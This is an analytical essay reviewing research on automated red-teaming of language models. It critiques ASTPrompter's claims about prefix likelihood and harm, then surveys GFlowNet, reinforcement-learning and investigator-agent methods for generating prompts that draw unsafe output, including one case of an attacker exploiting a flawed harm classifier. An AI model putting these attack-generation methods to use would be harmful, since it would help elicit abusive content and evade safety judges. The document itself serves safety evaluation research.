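The evidence that likely prefixes are more dangerous comes from a different plot, in which Hardy and colleagues grouped each generator's prefixes by log perplexity and showed how unsafe the target's output was in each group. They report that every baseline worked best at low perplexity and that their own attacker beat the baselines in every group.

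According to the caption, attacks succeed most at low perplexity "because they are higher probability to be sampled". That would explain a higher number of successes at low perplexity, but not why a given prefix should be more likely to succeed.

Suppose a generator writes 900 prefixes with a log perplexity below 5 and 100 with a log perplexity above 5, and 3% of each group draw unsafe output. The lower group will have 27 successes and the upper group 3. Prefixes in the two groups are equally dangerous, and the lower group has more successes only because the generator wrote nine times as many prefixes in that range.

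The caption's explanation is correct if the bars show the number of successes in each band, or that number divided by all the generator's prefixes (2.7% and 0.3% in the example). Both measures would fall at high perplexity simply because few prefixes are there. The explanation fails if the bars show successes divided by the prefixes in the same band (3% and 3%), and only this measure would show whether likelier prefixes are more dangerous.

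The paper doesn't make clear whether the bars show counts or rates within each band. The caption calls the chart a "histogram", which normally shows counts, but describes the quantity plotted as the "mean rate of unsafeness", which sounds like a rate within each band. The main text also refers to a higher rate of attack success. The bars probably show rates, and the paper's explanation of them is probably mistaken, but readers can't check because the paper gives neither the number of prefixes in each band nor the numerical rates.

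The reported shape also doesn't settle whether the bars show counts or rates. A plot of counts would probably peak at a log perplexity of around 3 or 4, where most of the prefixes are, while a plot of rates could be highest at the very bottom. The description in the text fits either, because the untuned model and the human-written prompts both reach a log perplexity of about 14, and 3 or 4 is already "low" on an axis that long.

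The ranges in the results table also limit what the plot could show even if it shows rates:

- AdvPrompter wrote nothing with a log perplexity below 3.014, so its best band can't be one that the other generators' most predictable prefixes fall into. Its "low" is roughly the untuned model's average.
- The *ASTPrompter* attacker wrote nothing above 7.551. The claim that it was the most effective at every perplexity can't extend beyond that point, where only AdvPrompter, the untuned model and the human-written prompts had any prefixes.
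- With 1,000 outputs per generator, the untuned model would have about 26 unsafe outputs to divide among all its bands. Moving two or three of them could change which band comes out highest.

The result for the *ASTPrompter* attacker has the most support, because it would be based on about 390 unsafe outputs. The baseline results, which are needed to generalize the finding to language models, are based on far fewer.

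### Why a likely prefix might do more harm

If the rates within bands really are higher at low perplexity, an obvious possible reason is that models perform better when a prompt's wording is more familiar to them. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) found that language models did better at tasks when the prompt had lower perplexity. The paper used this finding to choose prompts without labelled answers, by automatically paraphrasing a few seed prompts and selecting among the results by perplexity. Hardy and colleagues make a similar connection when they cite later work suggesting that prompting works best with simple instructions.

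The attacker's prefixes are meant to elicit unsafe output. A prefix that encourages abuse may well work better if its wording is likely under the target model, and a garbled version of the same prefix may lead the target to produce something unrelated. That would explain a higher unsafe rate among the attacker's likelier prefixes.

Familiarity is a much less convincing explanation for the untuned model. Nearly all of its prefixes are harmless, and a target that follows harmless text more faithfully should produce harmless text. If familiarity were the only cause, low perplexity should make the untuned model's prefixes slightly safer. So either another factor affects the baselines, the pattern there is noise, or the bars are counts after all.

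Low perplexity and harm could go together because both follow from the earlier turns of the conversation. Log perplexity here depends on everything that came before the prefix. Once a conversation has turned abusive, another line of abuse is quite predictable, so it gets a low log perplexity, and the target's next output is likely to be abusive too. Separate results for the first turn, when every conversation still consists of a harmless Reddit opening, would help to rule this out, but the paper pools all three turns.

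### Four attackers against four targets

Hardy and colleagues also trained attackers from the base models Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, and from TinyLlama. They then tested each attacker against every target, including targets it had not been trained against. The table shows the judge's unsafe score for the target's output, from 0 to 1, with the prefixes' mean log perplexity under that target in brackets.

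| Target | Llama attacker | Mistral attacker | Qwen attacker | TinyLlama attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.227 (3.170) | 0.701 (3.229) | 0.231 (2.500) | 0.070 (3.163) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.205 (2.920) | 0.758 (2.988) | 0.217 (2.178) | 0.059 (3.016) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.238 (2.070) | 0.705 (2.217) | 0.249 (1.170) | 0.069 (2.175) |
| TinyLlama | 0.223 (3.266) | 0.661 (3.621) | 0.245 (2.365) | 0.066 (2.782) |

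Which attacker wrote the prefixes accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the table. The attackers' average scores across the targets range from 0.07 for TinyLlama's attacker to 0.71 for Mistral's, while the targets' average scores across the attackers all fall between 0.30 and 0.32.

Perplexity explains very little of the variation in unsafe scores. Against Llama, the attackers from TinyLlama, Llama and Mistral wrote prefixes of nearly equal likelihood, with log perplexities of 3.163, 3.170 and 3.229. Their unsafe scores were 0.070, 0.227 and 0.701, a tenfold range. Qwen's attacker wrote the likeliest prefixes against every target, but its unsafe scores never exceeded those of Llama's attacker by more than a few hundredths. Its prefixes were nearly four times as likely per token under Qwen as under Llama, yet the unsafe scores were close, at 0.249 and 0.231. This comparison is loose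 because the two models split text into tokens differently, but one attacker wrote both sets of prefixes, so the kind of text should be much the same.

Hardy and colleagues suspect that Mistral's attacker did so well because the developers of Mistral-7B, unlike those of Llama, didn't filter harmful content out of its training data or take similar precautions. They conclude that safety measures during pretraining are important. This plausibly explains why Mistral makes a good attacker, since a model trained on more abusive text can produce more of it. By the same reasoning, Mistral should also be an easy target, but the table shows that it had the lowest unsafe score of the four targets against the attackers from Llama, Qwen and TinyLlama. Llama's precautions also gave it no visible protection against Mistral's attacker.

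The results from the attacker trained against Mistral also cast doubt on the idea that the efficient frontier is a limit set by the target model. Against Llama, its prefixes had a mean log perplexity of 3.229 and an unsafe score of 0.701. The attacker in the main results, which trained against Llama with a likelihood weight of 0.25, had 3.667 and 0.425. The Mistral-trained attacker therefore did better on both measures without ever training on Llama, and its prefixes were about 1.5 times as likely per token. The trade-off between likelihood and harm still holds for a given attacker and training method.

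### Two results for the same pairing

Llama's attacker against Llama appears in both the main and transfer results tables, but with puzzlingly different numbers. Its mean log perplexity falls from 3.667 in the main results to 3.170 in the transfer results, and its mean unsafe probability falls from 0.425 to 0.227.

A heavier likelihood weight would explain this, since it should produce likelier prefixes that do less harm, but the paper gives the weight only for the main results and not for the transfer results. Or these may be two training runs with the same settings that came out differently, in which case a single seed tells us little about any of these attackers. Either way, the pairing gives a fairer version of the headline. The attacker in the transfer results had likelier prefixes than the strongest baseline, the model fine-tuned on toxic prompts (3.170 against 3.527), and its mean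 unsafe probability was two times as high, not five (0.227 against 0.113).

The TinyLlama results are more troubling. In the earlier version of the paper, an attacker trained against TinyLlama drew toxic output from it 88.8% of the time. In the final version, the attacker trained against TinyLlama scores 0.066 on the same target, about what the untuned model scored against Llama. The later training run may have failed, or the earlier attacker may have found text that Detoxify classified as toxic but Llama Guard does not. Either way, the earlier result should now carry less weight.

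### Training a model on likely attacks

Hardy and colleagues argue that likely attacks are especially worth finding because they make good negative examples for safety training. They tried this on GPT-2 by training it to prefer an untuned model's responses to Reddit openings over a trained attacker's responses.

They then used TinyLlama's attacker against the original and retrained versions, in conversations started from two prompt datasets. The mean unsafe score of GPT-2's own output fell by roughly half, from 0.082 to 0.046 with one dataset and from 0.160 to 0.076 with the other. The score for prefix and output together fell by only 12% to 15%, which is unsurprising because retraining GPT-2 doesn't make the attacker's text safer.

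This is decent evidence that the attacker's text is useful for safety training, but not that it is useful *because* it is likely. GPT-2 might have improved just as much after training on unlikely attacks, or on the abusive half of any toxic dataset. Testing whether likelihood matters would require retraining a second copy of GPT-2 on prefixes from an attacker with a likelihood weight of zero, then running both copies against the same attacks.

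## Why the sign of the relationship depends on the comparison

Hardy and colleagues report that each of their five generators elicited the most harm with its likelier prefixes, yet likelihood barely predicted harm across the generators. Both findings can be true of the same target, because a relationship that holds within every group can vanish or reverse in pooled data when the groups have very different unsafe rates.

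### A reversal in numbers

In an invented example, a tester takes 1,000 prefixes from an untuned model and 1,000 from a trained attacker, runs them all against one target, and splits each set into likely and unlikely prefixes.

| Generator | Likely prefixes | Unsafe outputs | Unlikely prefixes | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 900 | 27 (3%) | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| Trained attacker | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
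| Both together | 1,100 | 147 (13%) | 900 | 321 (36%) |

Likely prefixes draw unsafe output more often than unlikely ones within each generator, but much less often when the generators are pooled, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Most of the likely prefixes come from the untuned model, whose prefixes hardly ever draw unsafe output from the target, while 89% of the unlikely ones come from the attacker. The bottom row therefore mostly compares the two generators.

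One remedy is to weight both generators equally in each column. Likely prefixes then score 31.5% and unlikely ones 20.5%, so the relationship has the same sign as it does within each generator.

The pooled figures are still useful to a moderator who doesn't know which generator a prefix from this pool came from. That moderator should worry more about an unlikely prefix. But this advice depends on how many prefixes the tester took from each generator. If the pool had only five attacker prefixes instead of 1,000, in the same proportions, the pooled rates would be about 3.1% for likely prefixes and 2.5% for unlikely ones.

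Separating the generators can still give the wrong answer. If an attacker's likely prefixes are mostly about sex and its unlikely ones mostly about politics, splitting them further by subject could reverse the sign again.

### What a trade-off curve leaves out

When Hardy and colleagues lowered the likelihood weight γ, their attackers wrote less likely prefixes and drew more unsafe output. It's tempting to conclude that making a prefix likelier would make it safer. The following invented case shows why that doesn't follow:

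| Prefix | Log perplexity | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild remark, plain wording | 2.5 | 6% |
| Mild remark, awkward wording | 3.5 | 4% |
| Abuse, plain wording | 4.0 | 60% |
| Abuse, awkward wording | 5.0 | 40% |

Suppose the attacker's reward is the unsafe rate minus γ times the log perplexity, a simplified version of the reward in *ASTPrompter*. The best choice is the plainly worded mild remark when γ is above 0.36 and the plainly worded abuse when it is below. Lowering γ past 0.36 therefore raises log perplexity from 2.5 to 4.0 and the unsafe rate from 6% to 60%. This apparent trade-off between likelihood and harm arises because the attacker switches from a mild remark to abuse. Within each kind of prefix, the likelier wording has the higher unsafe rate.

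Selection can also create a trade-off between harm and likelihood where none exists. Preference training favours prefixes with a high combined score for the two, and a prefix can score high by being very harmful or very likely. Among the favoured prefixes, the less likely ones will therefore tend to be more harmful, even if the two properties were unrelated among all the prefixes the attacker tried.

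Something similar probably happened in RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset from which Hardy and colleagues took extra training examples. To build it, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) drew 25,000 web sentences from each of four toxicity ranges and cut every sentence in half to make a prompt and a continuation. The toxicity scores of the two halves had a slightly negative correlation (−0.08), although one would expect rude openings to go with rude endings. Gehman and colleagues had deliberately over-represented the top ranges, which a sentence could reach because of either half.

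### What else changes with likelihood

The prefix's own toxicity is probably the most serious confounder, because it affects the output so strongly. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones. With no prompt, the figure was 33%.

The gap persists in newer models. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, report a "toxicity probability" of 98.75% for the base model Llama 3.1 8B on toxic prompts and 20.33% on non-toxic ones. For the version tuned to follow instructions, the figures are 62.79% and 2.58%. Tuning lowered both figures but raised the ratio between them from about 5 to about 24.

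Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as average toxicity scores, but an average of 98.75% is impossible when the expected maximum score for the same prompts is 0.84. The percentages are more likely to be the share of prompts that drew toxic output at least once, which is what Gehman and colleagues measured. Zhang and colleagues also describe the toxic set as prompts that elicit toxicity. If that description is right, the way the dataset's makers sorted the prompts would explain part of the gap.

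Even so, a slight imbalance in toxicity could make likelihood appear to matter when it doesn't. Suppose 30% of a generator's likely prefixes and 20% of its unlikely ones are toxic, and likelihood itself has no effect. With the figures for the base Llama model, likely prefixes would score 44% and unlikely ones 36%.

A prompt's topic affects its likelihood for reasons unrelated to danger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity. If an untuned model's least likely prefixes are mostly web addresses and code, few of them will draw unsafe output. The unsafe rate would then fall at high perplexity, as Hardy and colleagues report for their untuned model, even if wording had no effect.

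Prompt length also affects the comparison. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones. One reason is that the first tokens of a text are harder to predict because they have little context. If the first token has a negative log probability of 8 and each later token 3, a five-token prefix has a log perplexity of 4.0 and a twenty-token prefix 3.25. The longer prefix also has more room for an insult. The effect of length on perplexity should be weaker in the middle of a conversation, where earlier turns supply context.

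Wang and colleagues also found that repeated passages lower perplexity. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a token has appeared 20 times in a row. A language model may then assign high probability to another 20 repetitions, so the text has low perplexity even if it is incoherent. Loops like this can fill the highest-likelihood band, and that band's unsafe rate then depends on whether the repeated words are a greeting or a slur.

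Sampling temperature can affect both the prompts and the target's responses. A generator sampled at a low temperature produces text that is likelier and also on more conventional subjects, so likelihood and content change together. In the target, a low temperature makes rare outputs rarer. If a harmful token has a probability of 10% and a harmless one has 90%, a temperature of 0.7, which Hardy and colleagues used, lowers the harmful token's probability to about 4%. They also limited sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%, which would eliminate the harmful token. Their unsafe rates for mild prefixes may therefore be too low for a target sampled with fewer restrictions.

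The most extreme perplexity bands usually contain few prefixes. If a band has ten and none draws unsafe output, the 95% interval for its rate still reaches 28%. If one does, the band's rate is 10%, nearly four times the untuned model's overall rate of 2.6%. These rates are even less reliable because a few unusual prompts can account for much of the harmful output. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, sampled 100 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Most prompts never drew toxic output, but one drew it 27 times from Llama 3.1 8B and only three times from OLMo, a smaller open model. A band's rate can therefore depend on whether it happens to contain a prompt that works especially well on the target model.

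Chouldechova and colleagues' warning that judges can misread muddled replies applies here too. Gehman and colleagues found that their toxicity classifier's scores correlated with their own ratings at 0.83 on human-written text but only 0.65 on text from GPT-2. In the earlier example, 2% of outputs were truly unsafe and the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, so the measured rate was 6.7%. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe outputs after garbled prefixes but only 1% after fluent ones, the measured rate for fluent prefixes would be 2.8%. The unlikely, garbled prefixes would then seem more than twice as dangerous as the fluent ones, even though the true rate is 2% for both.

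### Do models respond better to familiar wording?

If these confounders don't explain the higher unsafe rates at low perplexity, familiar wording might. The main evidence comes from ordinary tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* compared about a hundred or more versions of the instructions for each task. On the largest OPT model (175 billion parameters), perplexity and accuracy in sorting news had a correlation of −0.77, so likelier instructions tended to work better.

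The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. For recognizing offensive tweets, the correlation was −0.50 on the smallest OPT model but +0.18 on the largest. Punctuation also explained part of the effect when the models translated single words, because instructions that put the word in quotation marks were both likelier and more successful. On the largest OPT model, the correlations were between −0.44 and −0.48 across all the instructions, but only between −0.28 and −0.38 among those with quotation marks. They stayed negative, which is decent evidence that familiarity has some effect. However, the experiments covered only fluent instructions that described the task accurately, a much narrower range of text than red-teaming prefixes.

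*FamiCom* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which Hardy and colleagues cite on simple instructions, mainly argues that familiarity alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Li and colleagues gave three models multiple-choice questions from 28 tasks, with worked examples from other tasks before each question. Familiarity had a rank correlation of 0.43 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.70 for a measure of how few reasoning steps the question needed, and 0.85 for the two measures combined.

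Even for the 0.43, Li and colleagues measured familiarity by how similar a prompt's most surprising tokens were to one another, rather than by perplexity, because this predicted accuracy better. "Simple" in their paper also means needing few reasoning steps, and a predictably worded insult doesn't need fewer steps than an oddly worded one.

Results on accuracy might apply only partly to harm. If familiar wording helps a model do what the prompt calls for, it should lead to more harmful output after abusive prefixes and less harmful output after polite ones, which include most of the untuned model's prefixes.

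Some harmless prompts do lead towards familiar but unpleasant phrases. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that drew highly toxic text from all five of their unmodified models. Many were toxic themselves, but some harmless ones ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". These harmless prompts are risky because they make a toxic continuation likely, and a prompt could do that whether or not its own wording was likely.

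Unfamiliar wording may make chat models refuse less often and answer less well. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent five chat models 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings. When the English requests had some phrases in Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often (63.2% of requests, down from 71.4%) but gave fewer unsafe answers (6.5%, down from 14.9%). Replies that neither refused nor gave useful harmful content rose from about 14% to 30%.

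The most likely explanation is that mixing languages avoided some refusals but produced worse answers. But the experiment also cut off every reply at 256 tokens, which could have removed harmful details from longer answers. On the other four models, the unsafe rate changed by at most about one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues did not measure likelihood, so it is only an assumption that the models assigned lower probability to the mixed-language requests.

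Perhaps wording matters only when it is very strange. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) found that a prompt's perplexity predicted failure only weakly unless it was above 100, a log perplexity of about 4.6. All five generator averages in Hardy and colleagues' Llama 3.1 experiment were below that.

### A test that could answer the question

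A decisive experiment would change how likely a prefix is while keeping its meaning, length and topic fixed. The experimenter could start with several hundred seed prefixes, ranging from polite to openly abusive, and get four paraphrases of each with the same number of tokens. Two should be likely under the target model and two unlikely, with a gap of at least 1 in log perplexity. The experimenter needs access to the target model's probability for each token in the prefix.

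Wording alone may have an effect. Goethals and colleagues had OLMo write news stories from 100 headlines, and a classifier labelled 49.8% of the stories right-leaning. After they replaced certain words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the share fell to 31.4%. They chose those words because earlier tests had linked them to right-leaning stories, so an arbitrary paraphrase would probably do less. They did not measure harm or likelihood.

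Keeping the meaning fixed is difficult. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025), in *How Toxic Can You Get?*, made models' replies more toxic by repeatedly rephrasing questions, but they selected the rephrasings for toxicity, so the questions may have become more provocative. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, used automatic filters to build paraphrases of harmless prompts. Each paraphrase had to score at least 0.60 for similarity of meaning to the original and at most 90% for character overlap with it. A minimum of 0.60 is too lenient when small changes in meaning could matter. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a judge found that translations and close paraphrases preserved the request's intent 92% to 94% of the time, but indirect rewordings only 82%. People should therefore check the paraphrases, and the experimenter should discard any set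 whose members differ noticeably in toxicity.

The source of the likelihood gap also matters. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts token by token to find how much of the difference in perplexity comes from the words of interest. The same check would identify pairs in which a comma or an unusual name accounts for most of the gap.

The experiment needs many outputs per paraphrase, but beyond a certain point it benefits more from extra seeds. Suppose the unsafe rate is about 20%, and the effect of likelier wording varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. In a comparison of one likely and one unlikely paraphrase per seed, the 95% interval for the average effect would be roughly:

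| Seeds | Outputs per paraphrase | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | ±6.6 points |
| 300 | 100 | ±1.8 points |
| 300 | 1,000 | ±1.7 points |
| 1,200 | 100 | ±0.9 points |

Zhou and colleagues' experiment resembles the first row, with 370 requests and one reply per wording. Only six of their 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and most of those showed less harm. They acknowledge that they could reliably detect an effect only when nearly four in five of the requests whose outcome changed did so in the same direction. Yet between 5% and 13% of requests were safe in the original wording and unsafe in at least one other. Wording can evidently matter a lot for individual requests even when its average effect is small, which is another reason to use many seeds.

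The experimenter could then fit a logistic regression, which models the log odds of an unsafe output. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) used this kind of regression to separate the causes of needless refusals. Here it would be

log [h / (1 − h)] = seed effect + generator effect + β × L + δ × L × T

where h is a paraphrase's unsafe rate, L is its log perplexity, and T is the toxicity of its seed. The generator is whoever or whatever wrote the paraphrase, and each one should supply both likely and unlikely versions. A negative β means that likelier wording does more harm when the seed isn't toxic, and δ shows how this changes as toxicity rises. If the familiarity explanation is right, β should be zero or positive and δ negative.

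The invented figures for the untuned model and the trained attacker show why the regression needs the generator effect. Without it, the estimated odds of drawing unsafe output would be 0.28 times as high for likely prefixes as for unlikely ones, rather than between 2.3 and 3.1 times as high.

The experimenter should resample whole seeds to calculate confidence intervals, because 100 outputs from one prefix are not 100 independent tests of wording. People should also label some outputs from both the likely and the unlikely paraphrases to check the judge. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the judge's agreement with a human was 0.92 for English replies and 0.81 for mixed-language ones (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), although they call the judge stable across languages. A similar drop between likely and unlikely paraphrases could hide a small effect of likelihood or produce a false one.

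With 300 seeds, four paraphrases of each and 100 outputs per paraphrase, the experiment would take 120,000 outputs, about a quarter as many as Perez and colleagues collected from their chatbot in 2022.

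## Methods that sample prompts by harm and naturalness together

A tester who wants prompts that are both natural and harmful doesn't first have to settle whether likely wording is more dangerous. The tester can build both requirements into the sampling, by giving each prompt x a probability of

q(x) = h(x)^a × p₀(x)^b / Z

where h(x) is the prompt's unsafe rate or a judge's harm score, p₀(x) is its probability under some model of natural text (the prior), and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The powers a and b set how much harm and naturalness count. *ASTPrompter* also rewarded both, but it trained an attacker to push a score as high as possible. An attacker that samples in proportion to a score should keep writing prompts with lower scores too, only less often.

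### How the powers shift the sample

Suppose only three prompts exist. An ordinary question has a prior probability of 0.90 and draws unsafe output 2% of the time. A leading question has a prior probability of 0.09 and draws unsafe output 30% of the time. A contrived request has a prior probability of 0.01 and draws unsafe output 90% of the time.

| Power on harm (a) | Power on prior (b) | Ordinary question | Leading question | Contrived request | Unsafe rate of the sample |
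|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 31% |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 49% | 49% | 59% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 87% | 13% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 64% | 7% | 26% |

When *a* is zero, the sampler reproduces natural text. Raising *a* shifts the sample towards the contrived request, and raising *b* shifts it back towards the ordinary question. Doubling both concentrates the sample on the leading question, which has the highest product of harm and prior.

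If the prior matches how often people type each prompt, then in the row with both powers at one, Z is the expected harm, 0.018 + 0.027 + 0.009 = 0.054. Each prompt's share of the sample equals its share of the unsafe outputs in use, so the sample follows the posterior distribution over prompts given an unsafe output. An attacker that only maximized the product would write only the leading question and miss the prompts that account for the other half of the expected harm.

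### GFlowNet red-teaming

An early version of this approach came from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. They trained their attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce things in proportion to a reward. Training reduces

(log [Z × p_attacker(x) / R(x)])²

where R(x) is h(x)^a × p₀(x)^b and the program learns Z along with the attacker. The loss is zero for every prompt only when the attacker writes each one with probability R(x)/Z.

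In the three-prompt example with both powers set to one, the leading question should make up half the sample. If the attacker writes it a quarter of the time, the loss is 0.48 and training makes it more common. At three quarters of the time, the loss is 0.16 and training makes it rarer, even though it scores better than the other two prompts. The loss applies to any prompt, whoever wrote it, so Lee and colleagues could train on stored prompts from earlier in the run as well as on new ones.

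For the harm score, the target answered each prompt five times, and the program averaged the logs of the judge's scores. A low score lowers this average more than it would lower an average of the scores themselves. If four replies score 0.9 and one scores 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.72, but the average of the logs corresponds to a score of 0.23. The attacker therefore gets the highest harm scores from prompts that draw unsafe replies nearly every time. Lee and colleagues then raised this score to the tenth power and left the prior at a power of one.

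The prior came from a copy of the attacker, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Lee and colleagues had tuned the attacker on 3,003 toxic prompts before the main training, and they seem to have made the copy after that step. If so, "natural" prompts in this experiment are those that resemble existing collections of harmful requests.

The prior also covers the whole prompt, with no division by length, so its effect can be very large. The paper lists three grammatical prompts with nearly the top harm score, whose log probabilities are −83, −88 and −26. The −26 prompt has ten words and the −83 prompt has seventeen, so length explains only about a third of the gap between them. The attacker should write the ten-word prompt more than 10²⁴ times as often as the seventeen-word one.

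Even raising the harm score to the tenth power can't offset a gap that large. A prompt with a harm score of 0.01 and a log probability of −26 would have a log reward of about −72. An attacker that followed the formula exactly would write this nearly harmless prompt more than 60,000 times as often as the highly harmful prompt at −83.

Lee and colleagues say the balance between the two powers is hard to get right, so they added a second stage to make it matter less. They collected the first-stage prompts with a harm score above 0.7 and a log probability above −100, then retrained the original model to imitate them. Every collected prompt counted equally, so the paper's three examples would have had the same weight.

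The −100 limit is loose for short prompts. It allows a log perplexity of up to 5 for a twenty-token prompt but up to 10 for a ten-token prompt, which is close to the 10.8 that a uniform guess among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would score. The naturalness of the final attacker's prompts therefore depends mostly on which prompts the first stage wrote.

### Results against chat models

The targets were GPT-2, Dolly-v2-7b and three small chat models with safety training: Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Guard classified the outputs of the models with safety training. The table shows unsafe rates for attackers trained against Gemma 2B, averaged over five runs of 1,024 prompts, and the rates when Lee and colleagues tried the same prompts on other models.

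| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 shown five toxic prompts | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-2 tuned on toxic prompts | 3.9% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| The same with a novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
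| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

The attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had the highest unsafe rate on Gemma 2B, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt also worked on Mistral but failed on the other nine models tested. The two-stage GFlowNet attacker was less successful on Gemma 2B but far more successful on nearly all the other models.

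On Gemma 2B, the first stage alone did worse than GPT-2 with five examples and no training. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety-tuned models give the attacker too few successes to learn from. Another possible reason is the size of the prior, which can make the formula heavily favour short, harmless prompts. The second stage removes these prompts by discarding everything with a low harm score.

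The harm score is only as reliable as the classifier that assigns it. When Lee and colleagues trained an attacker against Llama 2 with a hate-speech classifier in place of Llama Guard, the attacker learned to exploit the classifier. In four printed examples, Llama 2 refused outright, but the classifier scored the exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96. Llama Guard scored them at 0.02 or below.

None of these results measures how naturalness relates to success. The main comparisons plot the unsafe rate against diversity, meaning how much the prompts differ in content. Varying the power on harm produced a tradeoff between success and diversity in first-stage attackers, which the second stage largely removed. But a diverse set of prompts can be natural or garbled, and the paper's evidence on naturalness is mainly examples.

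### Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty

Earlier attackers learned to maximize a harm score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Perez and colleagues penalized drift from a model they had already tuned on successful questions. The attacker converged on questions about being invisible under their weakest penalty, but under their strongest, its questions were about as varied and as successful as the human-written ones. Hong and colleagues found that a heavier penalty made prompts more diverse but less effective, and that none of the weights they tried achieved both.

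It is easy to conclude that a drift penalty asks for the wrong thing, but the mathematics says otherwise. If r(x) is the harm reward and λ the weight of the penalty, the attacker that maximizes the objective is

p_attacker(x) ∝ p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/λ)

which is also a prior multiplied by a function of harm. In the three-prompt example, with λ at 0.2 and the unsafe rate as the reward, the best attacker would write the ordinary question 43% of the time, the leading question 18% and the contrived request 39%. An attacker that writes one prompt over and over hasn't reached this optimum.

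If the reward is the log of the harm score, the formula becomes p₀(x) × h(x)^(1/λ). When λ is 0.1, this is the distribution Lee and colleagues aimed for. They acknowledge in a footnote that, for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness. Much of their method's advantage over the drift-penalty attacker must therefore come from the shape of the reward, the training method, and the second stage.

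The objectives still differ in how they treat the prior. A drift penalty always leaves the prior at a power of one, because the same weight controls how natural and how varied the prompts are. A tempered objective lets the tester choose that power separately. Lee and colleagues left it at one, so their main experiments don't show whether choosing a different power helps.

A drift penalty can also keep prompts quite ordinary. Hong and colleagues combined one with rewards for novelty and found 196 prompts that drew replies rated toxic by a judge from Llama 2's chat model. One printed prompt was a question about what a child can do for a parent. The model replied that children can't provide any support, and the judge gave this a toxicity probability of 85%. The reply is odd and dismissive, but few people would call it toxic, so it is worth reading the replies when natural prompts seem to cause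 harm.

### Investigator agents

Another approach starts from the output and works backwards. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to read a passage y and write a prompt x that would lead the target to produce it. By Bayes' theorem, the prompts most likely to lie behind the passage follow

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

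This is the sampling formula with both powers at one, and with the probability of a particular output in place of a harm score.

Li and colleagues' objective is to maximize the average of

log p_target(y | x) − β₁ log p_investigator(x | y) + β₂ log p_target(x)

The first term rewards prompts that make the passage likely, the middle term rewards variety, and the last rewards prompts to which the target assigns high probability. With β₁ and β₂ both at one, the best investigator samples from the posterior. In general, it raises the output's probability to the power 1/β₁ and the prompt's to β₂/β₁. In an experiment on web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which gives powers of about 1.7 and 0.17. Naturalness therefore had a tenth of the weight of success, whereas the posterior weights them equally.

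Li and colleagues trained the investigator in three stages. They first collected prompts, recorded the target's replies and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. The investigator then wrote several prompts for each passage, and they trained it to prefer those that gave the passage a higher probability. Finally, they repeated this preference training in rounds, penalizing prompts that investigators from earlier rounds would have written, so that each new investigator had to find a different strategy. The combined investigator draws on all the rounds.

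The objective measures a prompt's likelihood under the target, but the preference training keeps the investigator close to an earlier version of itself. The target and that earlier version should be fairly similar in the web-text experiment, where investigator and target both started as the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but they may differ after either model has had further training.

Most of the other experiments targeted the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the investigator after the first stage with the final combined investigator.

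| What the investigator had to elicit | Test cases | First stage only | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact harmful sentence | 574 | 2.6% | 97.7% |
| Compliance with a harmful request | 50 | 42% | 98% |
| A common misconception | 3,600 | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| Signs of a psychological disorder | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.7% |

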